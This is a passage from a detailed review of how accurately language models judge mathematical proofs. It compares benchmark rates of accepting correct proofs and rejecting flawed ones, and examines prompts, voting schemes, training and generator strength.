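| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 21.8% | 96.1% | 33.7% | 49.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% | 48.5% |

Kong and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Skill at writing proofs has a correlation of 0.784 with the TNR (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94), −0.492 with the TPR (−0.84 to 0.15) and 0.214 with balanced F1 (−0.44 to 0.72). The intervals are wide because there are only 11 data points, and only the correlation with the TNR is clearly different from zero.

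Even that correlation depends on the two weakest writers, Intern-S2 and gpt-oss-120b. Without them, it drops to 0.60, which can't be distinguished from chance with nine data points. The writing scores are also sensitive to how the benchmark is put together. GPT-5.5's score on the full doctoral-level set fell from 66.1% in the benchmark's first version, with 296 problems, to 48.9% in the revised one, with 245.

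Kong and colleagues take the result to mean that detecting critical errors draws on the same abilities as constructing rigorous proofs. Their table also fits another interpretation, in which models that write better proofs simply reject more proofs, whether or not they are correct. The TPR varies even more than the TNR, from 53% to 99%, and the two rates have a correlation of about −0.85 across the 11 settings. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best proof writer, rejects nearly half of the correct proofs. Writing skill correlates with the TNR alone, but the correlation disappears when the two rates are averaged (it is about −0.16). The percentages suggest that only 46 of the 91 proofs are correct, so the individual TPRs are rough, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too wide to be sampling error.

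The weak link between proof writing and balanced F1 has some outside support. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier models on pass-or-fail agreement, at 1 to 10% of the cost. But a single agreement figure combines the rates for valid and flawed proofs, so it could hide a real difference in error detection.

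A correlation between models also can't show that learning to do mathematics makes a model a better checker, because larger models with more training may just be better at both. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the causal question more directly by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it only for right final answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its checking did not improve. On their own benchmark it stayed within a point of the untrained model, and on four others it did slightly worse. Its balanced accuracy on IMO-level proofs fell from 53.8% to 52.4%, close to chance both times. The same model trained for equally long on proofs with labelled steps reached 66.4%.

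This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that a model gets better at checking as a by-product of getting better at solving. It is weaker evidence about proofs, because a model can learn to find final answers without learning to justify them, and a large model may behave differently from one of this size.

### The awkward case of Claude Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks third of the 11 models at writing proofs and seventh at rejecting flawed ones. It wrote correct proofs 51% of the time on the matched problems, compared with 6% for gpt-oss-120b, yet the two models' verification rates on the full set of 888 are almost identical. Without Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation between writing skill and TNR rises to about 0.88.

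Claude is a single exception and doesn't refute the correlation, but if the ability to write a rigorous proof were enough for catching errors, Claude should reject far more flawed proofs than gpt-oss-120b does. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 also differ as verifiers, although they write proofs equally well, at 37.1%. Gemini accepts nearly every correct proof and GPT-5.2 only 61% of them, but GPT-5.2 correctly rejects 15 percentage points more of the flawed ones. Writing skill is evidently not sufficient for good error detection, though it may be necessary, since no poor writer in the table has a high TNR.

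Claude may miss the errors when it reads somebody else's proof, or it may notice them and judge them forgivable. The table doesn't show which, but it does suggest that Claude's leniency varies. The second scoring can only lower a TNR, so Claude must have rejected at least 47% of the flawed proofs on the matched doctoral problems, compared with 38% across the whole set.

### Newer models

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested more recent models on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, a set of about 1,000 model-written proofs with human grades. They report only balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, a balanced accuracy of B means that neither can be lower than 2B − 100%.

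| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, Hard2Verify | TNR at least | Balanced accuracy, IMO-GradingBench | TNR at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 66% | 80.7% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 62% | 81.8% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 72% | 85.4% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 71% | 83.2% | 66% |

None of the three newer Claude models can therefore be as lenient on these proofs as Opus 4.8 was on VerifierBench. It is unclear whether the models changed or these proofs are easier to judge, because nobody has published results for Opus 4.8 and its successors on the same set. The newer models also don't look better than GPT-5, whose rates for whole proofs in the original Hard2Verify test give a balanced accuracy of about 90%. That comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the margin of error is wide with only 42 correct proofs.

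*SnapJudge* (2026) includes a small test that gives both rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used proofs from withdrawn ICLR submissions, 17 in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The prompt told the model that every published proof has some defect and asked how much work it would take to fix this one, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a score of five or more counts as a rejection, the model rejected 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and accepted 11 of the 13 correct ones. That is a TNR of 71% and a TPR of 85%, but with so few proofs the true TNR could be anywhere from about 47% to 87%.

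There appear to be no published figures that separate TPR from TNR on proofs for the GPT-6 series, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the evidence covers only earlier models. GPT-6 Astra does appear in a different benchmark that is also called *VerifierBench* (2026), where models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its task. It ranked first of 19 models. Every model had a lower TPR (21% to 70%) than TNR (79% to 96%), the reverse of the usual pattern. Writing a checking program is a different skill from reading a proof, so these rates are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would judge one. They do show that language models' tendency to accept too much does not extend to every kind of checking.

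## The view that weak verifiers can find errors but are badly prompted

A verifier's error rates depend on its prompt as well as the model, so a low TNR may be partly due to the prompt. Naik and colleagues proposed this explanation in April 2026. They agree that weak verifiers fail mainly by accepting flawed proofs, but attribute this more to general-purpose prompts than to a lack of mathematical ability.

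### Six models and three prompts

The study compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models: gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. The models judged olympiad proofs from three human-graded sets (IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena). Each model judged every proof three times under each of three prompts. One prompt gives minimal instructions, another uses a seven-point marking scale, and the third, GIMO, requires a strict check of every step.

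Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The gap is small for models of such different sizes, and nearly all of it comes from the small models accepting more flawed proofs.

A bad prompt could reduce accuracy more than a weak model did. The GIMO prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models. It brought most models' false acceptances close to zero but made them reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier working step by step misses the proof's overall structure, which would resolve what looks like a local problem. Still, the small models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models under all three prompts.

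### Copying an error and repairing a gap

To find out why small models miss errors, Naik and colleagues read explanations from verifiers that had accepted flawed proofs. They describe two failures and illustrate both with examples from gpt-oss-120B under the minimal prompt.

In the first, the verifier restates the flawed reasoning without testing it and approves it. The example proof combines inequalities in an invalid way. A typical mistake of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. For example, 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, but 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. The model caught the error in the proof when a different prompt told it to identify the premises of each step and check whether the conclusion follows.

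In the second failure, the verifier silently repairs the proof. In the example, the proof's case analysis was incomplete, and the verifier made up the missing justification and accepted the proof. The prompt that fixed this asks the verifier what it would have to change to make the proof correct and tells it to reject the proof if any concrete change is needed, so the model's repair now counts as evidence of a flaw.

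Silent repair supports the prompting view better than copying does. A verifier that fills a gap evidently has some of the mathematics it needs, but it wrongly supplies the missing argument itself instead of requiring the proof to contain it. A verifier that copies a false step shows no such ability unless it catches the error under another prompt. Naik and colleagues report that both failures are common in all their models, but they give no counts, so it is unclear how many false acceptances come from silent repair.

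Silent repair also occurs outside olympiad proofs. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle solution that drew a conclusion from two facts but omitted the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, but all the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

### Twelve prompts for 140 errors

Naik and colleagues then tested whether better prompts could get a small model to find errors it had missed. They took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. The dataset includes grades but not the locations of errors, so GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote a collection of prompts, aiming to have, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt that led gpt-oss-120B to the right error. A prompt succeeded on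 a proof only if gpt-oss-120B rejected the proof and, in a separate query, judged that the objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

The search ended with 12 prompts that together found all but three of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says all but five). One tells the model to pretend "not to know much math" and demand a justification for everything, another tells it to look for false lemmas, and a third tells it to assume the proof is wrong. The third was the strictest, but it found only 108 errors by itself. The first two gave different results on 51% of the problems.

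This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120B can recognize most of these errors when something directs its attention to them. A model that rejected proofs blindly would not have matched the descriptions so often. But the conclusion that weak verifiers only need better prompts has several problems.

Finding an error with at least one of 12 prompts does not give a usable verdict. If a model accepts a proof under eleven prompts and objects under one, somebody has to decide whether the objection is sound, which is the original task again. Rejecting every proof that draws an objection would be far too harsh. On the full benchmark, the harshest of the prompts caused 37.3% of correct proofs to be rejected, so this rule would reject at least that many. Naik and colleagues also say that these prompts are too strict to serve as general verifiers.

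The error descriptions may also be wrong. Naik and colleagues checked only 15 of the 140 by hand, and even if all 15 were right, the true share of bad descriptions could be as high as about 18%. The figure of 137 comes from the proofs that guided the search. Claude Code had instructions to write general prompts, but parts of them look fitted to particular proofs. For example, the false-lemma prompt includes a warning about claims that removing an edge splits a tree (a graph without loops) into pieces of a certain size, along with a counterexample.

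Some of the 137 detections may be due to the number of attempts rather than the prompts. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues noticed in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that a verifier often finds the mistake in at least one of several attempts under the same prompt. A useful control would have been to run one ordinary prompt twelve times and count the errors found at least once.

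The prompts also transferred unevenly to other models. The smaller gpt-oss-20B reported errors in 137 of the 140 flawed proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B did so in only 90. For each model, about 85% of the reported errors matched the descriptions. Qwen may need its own prompts, or it may be unable to find the errors it missed, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

### Putting the verdict to a vote

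To get a usable verdict, Naik and colleagues ran a second search for prompts and a voting rule that would maximize balanced accuracy. Claude Code worked on the same 200 proofs for 30 rounds, and the researchers chose the best configuration using another 400 proofs.

The winner makes 12 calls to the model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a specialized one, for example to check the conditions of every theorem or to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. The winner accepts a proof if at least eight calls accept it. Several of these prompts are more lenient than those from the first search. One has the verifier look hard for flaws but accept small gaps that a reader could easily fill.

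According to the paper, the vote raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points over the best of the three original prompts for each model, though its figures for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, 75.5% before and 85.2% after, give a gain of 9.7 points. The prompts had been tuned only on gpt-oss-120B, and none of the 200 proofs used in the search came from ProofBench or ProofArena, so the improvement carries over to new models and new proofs.

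The best reply to the objection about strictness is that the vote reduced both kinds of mistake. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the vote accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. A change in strictness alone would have lowered one rate and raised the other. The benchmark's 1,000 proofs include the 200 from the search, but those 200 can't account for much of the result. At least 659 of the 1,000 are flawed, so even if the vote rejected all 140 flawed proofs from the search, it accepted no more than about 18% of the other flawed proofs.

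The vote brought gpt-oss-120B's false-acceptance rate down to that of Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning. It still accepted almost three times as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.2 at high reasoning, which accepted only 5% but also rejected correct proofs more often.

The vote also probably doesn't work by bringing out the ability found in the first search. A proof fails only if at least five of the 12 calls reject it, so if only one specialized prompt notices an error, the other calls outvote it. Much of the benefit may come from averaging out unreliable judgments, but repetition alone doesn't explain it. When Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and picked the most favourable threshold afterwards, it did worse than the varied prompts. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt improved little on the ordinary prompt. Varied prompts probably help because their mistakes are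 less likely to coincide.

A structured procedure also did well in a small test on research-level mathematics. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), verifiers with a direct prompt repeatedly accepted some flawed proofs and rejected valid ones over unstated conventions. An agent that had to confirm each suspected flaw before rejecting a proof caught all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. With only 10 flawed proofs, its true TNR could be as low as about 70%.

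### How often a verifier agrees with itself

The small models' verdicts were also less repeatable. Naik and colleagues define self-consistency as the share of proofs on which a verifier gives the same verdict in all three runs. The small models trailed the frontier models by up to 25 points on this measure, and the most consistent small model was still about 7.6 points behind the least consistent frontier model.

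The measure is easier to interpret with a little probability. If a verifier accepts a given proof with probability q on each run, then

Chance of three matching verdicts = q³ + (1 − q)³ = 1 − 3q(1 − q)

Self-consistency is 25% on a proof where the verifier's verdict is effectively a coin toss. Qwen3.5-35B had a self-consistency of 76.8% on ProofBench, which is what a verifier would score if its verdicts were coin tosses on 31% of proofs and fully consistent on the rest. With the vote, it rose to 92.0%, which corresponds to coin tosses on about 11% of proofs.

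Inconsistency between runs gives the prompting view some support, because a verifier that catches an error in one run and misses it in the next can't be entirely incapable of detecting it. But baseless objections also appear in some runs and not others, so a detection in one run out of three is weak evidence of understanding.

High self-consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a verifier that accepts everything is perfectly consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives a less extreme example, comparing two small judges on general tasks. Llama-3-8B repeated its rating in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%. On mathematics, however, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.03 for Llama, compared with 0.51 for Qwen.

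Language-model judges often change their verdicts when run again on the same case. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable of three models gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from a test of chatbot answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a judge comparing two answers needs 11 runs on average before its majority verdict settles. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Benjamin Grayzel reports that gpt-oss-120B's agreement with human pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 82.9% to 87.5% over four runs on the same 200 proofs. A difference of three or four percentage points between two prompts, each run once on a set of that size, may therefore be noise.

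### What a stricter prompt or more training changes

The effect of a prompt can be much larger than that. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues tested several prompts on 204 competition proofs, few of them correct, taking the majority of five verdicts on each proof. They report precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall, which is the TPR. Precision depends on how many of the proofs in the set are correct, so the last column converts it into the number of flawed proofs accepted for every correct proof in the set. "General" is a step-by-step prompt adapted from ProcessBench, and "OPC" is the grading prompt from *The Open Proof Corpus*.

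| Verifier and prompt | Precision | TPR | Flawed proofs accepted per correct proof in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B, OPC, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B, GIMO, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 0.97 |
| gpt-oss-120B, General | 41.8% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
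| gpt-oss-120B, GIMO | 94.1% | 45.1% | 0.03 |

Switching from the general prompt to GIMO cut the number of flawed proofs Qwen3-30B accepted to a seventh and lowered its TPR by about 13 points. That is a large improvement from a change of wording, but the same prompt made gpt-oss-120B reject more than half of the correct proofs. A prompt that corrects one model's leniency can make another too strict to be useful, so a benchmark that gives every verifier the same prompt will overstate the ability of some and understate that of others.

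Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human label. With the lenient OPC prompt, training brought the model's results close to those of the untrained model with the GIMO prompt. With the GIMO prompt, training made the model slightly more lenient. After training, results were similar with both prompts, as one would expect if training mainly taught the model how strict the graders were.

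They checked this with solutions to 19 hard problems that have numerical answers. Half of the solutions reached the right answer, so a verifier that accepted at random would have a precision of 50%. Under the OPC prompt, precision was 60.4% before training and 62.6% after, a difference within the noise. Meanwhile, the share of solutions with right answers that the model accepted fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply balanced accuracy fell from about 62% to 53%. Some solutions with right answers may have deserved rejection for poor reasoning, but that can't explain why accepted solutions were hardly more likely to be right than before training.

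Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model became better calibrated and learned to spot signs of a weak proof, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the mathematics. Their test proofs don't rule this out, because Gemini models wrote most of the correct ones. Rewarding only the verdict may be part of the problem. Kong and colleagues later used a reward that also depends on whether the verifier's objections match the experts'.

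These results partly support the prompting view. Changing a prompt's wording can greatly reduce how often a verifier accepts flawed proofs, but it may do so by making the verifier stricter overall, without improving its ability to tell correct proofs from flawed ones.

### Other explanations for the gap

Longer reasoning may help as much as better prompts. When Naik and colleagues ran the small models at high reasoning effort on a sample of 400 proofs, balanced accuracy and self-consistency improved. For gpt-oss-120B, high effort with an ordinary prompt gave better balanced accuracy than the vote without high effort. The effect depends on the model. Grayzel found that gpt-oss-120B's agreement with human graders rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 84% when it used four times as many reasoning tokens.

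Grayzel offers another explanation for the gap, which is that weak verifiers lack mathematics that a reference solution can supply. The cheap judges that matched frontier models in his test were all given a correct proof. His figures for gpt-oss-120B on IMO-GradingBench imply a TPR of 89% and a TNR of 82% from a single call, about as good overall as the 12-call vote without a reference. But he didn't run the same judges without the reference, he used the highest reasoning settings, and he counted a score of six as a pass, so the reference may not fully explain these results.

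Mahdavi and colleagues made that kind of comparison, with mixed results. On a version of ProofBench, adding a marking scheme to the OPC prompt raised Qwen3-30B's precision from 39% to 61% but lowered its TPR by about six points. The precision of the stronger gpt-oss-120B rose less, from 74% to 80%. One would expect this pattern if the scheme supplies something that weaker models lack. On the 204 proofs in the table, however, the scheme hardly helped either model.

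Detailed grading instructions did not remove most of the judges' leniency in *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a test on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. This suggests that prompts are not the main obstacle. The judges received a rubric for each problem that experts had revised to match their own grading, but Llama 4 Maverick still passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human graders passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

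*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* compares the effect of the model with the effect of the prompt, using four models and three grading prompts. Its measure of agreement with human grades is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Changing the prompt changed a model's score by 0.04 to 0.12 in single runs, while the best and worst models under the same prompt differed by 0.33 to 0.40. The test used only 48 solutions, and every prompt came with a reference solution and a marking scheme, which probably reduced the effect of the prompt's wording.

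In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) drew the opposite practical conclusion from Naik and colleagues. They hold that reliably checking open-ended proofs still requires the strongest models, which were too expensive for their purposes. They therefore chose problems with known final answers, so that gpt-oss-120B only had to compare the answer and check that the argument was complete. This simpler check was right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions, judged against GPT-5.4's verdicts after the researchers resolved disagreements by hand.

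## The view that the proof being checked sets the rate

Petrov and colleagues got reliable verdicts from a cheap verifier by giving it solutions that were easier to check. A verifier's TPR and TNR may therefore depend on what it checks as well as on the model and its prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Variation in Verification* by varying the problem, the generator and the verifier.

The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models served as both generator and verifier. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks, eight in mathematics and four in general knowledge, science and logic. All the problems have known answers, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the share of right answers across all 15 models measured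 how easy the problem was. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's solutions per problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the known answer.

### Hard problems and false rejections

Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions as the problems got easier, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. This held in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and in mathematics it also held under two other prompts.

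Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so on a hard problem it may reject a correct solution because its own answer is wrong. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which match in colour, and the bags end up the same if he returns either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. A small Qwen model answered correctly. GPT-4o, as verifier, also counted two of the six outcomes as favourable, but it still gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

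GPT-4.1-mini was used to check GPT-4o's explanations for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained one. That is a large share, but it leaves most false rejections unexplained.

Some of the others may not be mistakes. Zhou and colleagues counted any solution with a right final answer as correct, but prompted the verifier to identify "any mistakes". In ProcessBench, right answers rested on flawed reasoning far more often on hard problems. If the same was true of these solutions, a careful verifier would reject more right-answer solutions on hard problems, and its measured TPR would fall even if it never rejected a sound argument.

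### Strong generators and missed errors

The second finding is more directly about error detection. As generators got stronger, the TNR fell sharply, while the TPR rose only a little from an already high level. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The same verifier would therefore look fairly good at catching errors or almost useless, depending on which model wrote the solutions.

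Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems. To control for difficulty, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution from each generator per problem.

They attribute the fall to the kinds of errors that generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving an answer. Strong generators more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A check of 98,782 wrong solutions using GPT-4.1-mini found fewer of the errors typical of weak generators as generators got stronger.

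The difference appears in a problem where two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 or both choose an odd prime, so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 itself and rejected the solution. GPT-4o omitted the case where both choose 2 but made no other error, and its answer was 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, although it had calculated the correct answer when checking Llama's.

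The verifier clearly had the mathematics it needed to reject GPT-4o's solution, but it followed the given argument instead of working out its own answer. A simple model shows how this could produce both findings. Suppose a verifier works out its own answer for a share s of solutions, rejects a solution if the answers differ, and accepts everything else. Let a be the chance that its own answer is right, and m the chance that it arrives at the same wrong answer as a wrong solution. Then

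TPR = 1 − s(1 − a)

TNR = s(1 − m)

With s = 0.5 and m = 0, the TPR is 95% and the TNR is 50% on easy problems, where a = 0.9. On hard problems, the TPR drops to 70% because a falls to 0.4, while the TNR stays at 50%. A polished wrong solution lowers the TNR by reducing s, because nothing in it prompts the verifier to redo the problem.

The model also explains why some verifiers did worse than chance on hard logic problems with three answer options. A verifier that always solves the problem itself and always gets it wrong will reject every correct solution. Since there are only two wrong options, its answer matches a wrong solution's half the time, and it accepts those solutions. Its TNR is therefore 50% and its balanced accuracy 25%.

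Having the verifier work out its own answer first doesn't fully fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to solve every problem before judging the solution, its TNR still fell as generators got stronger. Either it reached the same wrong answers as the strong generators, or it accepted their solutions despite having a different answer.

Two features of the data may exaggerate the effect. The first is errors in the answer key or in the automatic comparison of answers. Suppose that 1% of right answers are marked wrong. These make up less than 1% of the "wrong" solutions from a generator that is right 40% of the time, but 16% of those from one that is right 95% of the time. A good verifier should accept these mislabelled solutions, and doing so could cut its measured TNR from 68% to 57%. Zhou and colleagues used several answer checkers to limit such errors, and a drop to 17% would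 require far more of them.

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may make similar mistakes, which could explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%. Shared family can't explain the general pattern, because the TNR fell as generator strength increased for nearly all 15 verifiers.

### When strong and weak verifiers perform alike

The third finding is that, across all problems, models that solve more problems also have higher balanced accuracy as verifiers, much as better proof writers reject more flawed proofs on AdvancedMathBench. But the relationship depends on difficulty. It is nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9, while on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levels off at about 65%. In one difficult group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70%.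 Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice someone else's mistake in it, since in the easiest group Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly everything but differed by about ten points in balanced accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues then compared a strong verifier, GPT-4o, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B. For each they measured the gain from verification, meaning how much the share of right answers rises once the rejected solutions are thrown out. GPT-4o's advantage shrank in three situations:

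- On the easiest problems, both verifiers accept nearly all correct solutions.
- On the hardest problems, neither verifier can judge solutions well.
- On solutions by strong generators, both verifiers miss most of the errors.

On the easiest problems, a strong verifier's advantage is also limited because few solutions are wrong. If 95% of a generator's solutions are right, even a perfect verifier can raise accuracy by only five percentage points, so two verifiers with very different TNRs will produce similar gains. The result for strong generators is more troubling because the TNRs themselves move closer together. On the strongest generator's solutions to logic problems, both TNRs fell below 50%, and the weak verifier's was higher than GPT-4o's.

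This seems to contradict the claim that error detection separates strong verifiers from weak ones, since the gap between them shrinks when errors become hard to find. Hard2Verify suggests a narrower conclusion. Its generators, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are stronger than any that Zhou and colleagues used, yet the TNR for single steps ranged from 10% to 79% among the general language models tested as verifiers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B probably performed alike because the errors were too hard for both, and a stronger verifier would have opened the gap again.

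The dependence on the generator also means that a verifier can help a weaker model more than a stronger one. When GPT-4o filtered solutions to a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors.

### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Llama-3.3-70B reached a balanced F1 of 58.0% on ProcessBench but only 2.5% on the same first-error task in Hard2Verify, as Pandit and colleagues report. A specialized process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, fell from 78.3% to 37.3%. The separate rates show where the losses came from. ProcessBench has four problem sets, of which the table gives the easiest and the hardest:

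| Verifier | ProcessBench, grade-school set (TPR / TNR) | ProcessBench, hardest set (TPR / TNR) | Hard2Verify (TPR / TNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9% / 72.5% | 90.5% / 28.2% | 97.6% / 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.9% / 62.8% | 90.9% / 36.6% | 42.9% / 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% / 70.0% | 65.6% / 45.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% / 40.6% | 28.6% / 26.2% | 50.0% / 9.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B already show the asymmetry between the two rates in ProcessBench, where they accept more than 90% of the correct solutions in the hardest set but locate only about a third of the errors. Not all models show it. Qwen2.5-7B rejects most correct solutions even to grade-school problems, and GPT-4o rejects a much larger share of correct solutions as the problems get harder.

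Llama fell from 58.0% to 2.5% entirely because it got worse at detecting errors, since it accepted correct solutions on Hard2Verify at least as often as before. Both rates fell for Qwen2.5-72B, although its TPR on Hard2Verify was much higher in the later rerun.

The ProcessBench figures also disagree with the first finding of Zhou and colleagues. All four verifiers have a lower TNR on the hardest set than on the grade-school set, although open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions in both. A likely reason is that ProcessBench verifiers must locate the first error, which gets harder as solutions get longer and more intricate, whereas Zhou and colleagues only required the verifier to reject the solution. Two Qwen3 models they tested that reason at length before answering also had a higher TNR on easier problems. The idea that difficulty affects only the TPR therefore seems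 to hold for quick overall verdicts but not for verification in general.

The ProcessBench TPRs help address the earlier doubt about flawed reasoning behind right answers, because experts confirmed that the correct solutions contained no errors. From the easiest set to the hardest, the TPRs of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B fell by only about six points. GPT-4o's fell by 26 points, so some verifiers do reject more correct solutions when the problem is hard.

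Generator strength can't explain all of the drop between the two benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues used harder problems as well as stronger generators, and 78.5% of their solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. They also told annotators to mark unsupported leaps as errors.

### Checking one's own work and a relative's

Hard2Verify offers a cleaner comparison of generators, because three models attempted the same 80 problems. Pandit and colleagues had each model check the steps written by all three. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. Claude, which accepts most steps regardless of which model wrote them, could not find the errors in the stronger models' work.

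This supports the second finding of Zhou and colleagues with real proofs and expert labels, but a more accurate generator's errors aren't always harder to catch. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch.

The mixture of generators also affects the benchmark's headline rates. Only four of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so 68 of the 158 flawed solutions came from the generator whose errors are easiest to catch. The verifiers' TNRs would probably have been lower if Gemini had written all the flawed solutions.

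In the same data, Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also more likely to accept its own correct steps, though its TPR varied less from one generator to another. Gemini also had its lowest TNR on its own solutions. Both Gemini results are consistent with leniency towards its own work. However, GPT-5 also had its lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors are hard for another strong verifier to detect too. The published results don't show how much of Gemini's difficulty with those errors comes from having written them.

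A model might also share blind spots with others in its family, which often have similar training data. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checks by models from the same family and from other families, using 37 models, and found that verification across families was especially effective. In the simple model above, a verifier from the same family would have a higher m, because it would more often arrive at the same wrong answer. However, their tasks have known answers, so the result may not carry over to a missing case in a proof, which verifiers from every family might overlook.

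### Planted errors

The errors discussed so far arose while models tried to solve problems. Researchers can also plant errors in correct proofs, which takes less work and lets them choose the kind of error. Pandit and colleagues avoided this because planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. If the proof affects the rate, the same verifier could have very different rates for the two kinds of error.

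*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* has results for both kinds. The planted errors are in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error was meant to cost a particular number of marks. In the version written by humans, the most common were logical gaps (35%) and misapplied theorems (23%). The natural errors are in the model-written proofs of ProofBench. Two Qwen3.5 models graded both sets out of seven, with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. Agreement is again 1 when perfect and 0 at chance, and a positive bias means that the grader gave too many marks on average:

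| Grader | Agreement, planted | Agreement, natural | Bias, planted | Bias, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reference | 0.02 | 0.70 | +3.23 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reference | 0.36 | 0.80 | +1.54 | +0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without | 0.06 | 0.47 | +0.63 | +1.98 |
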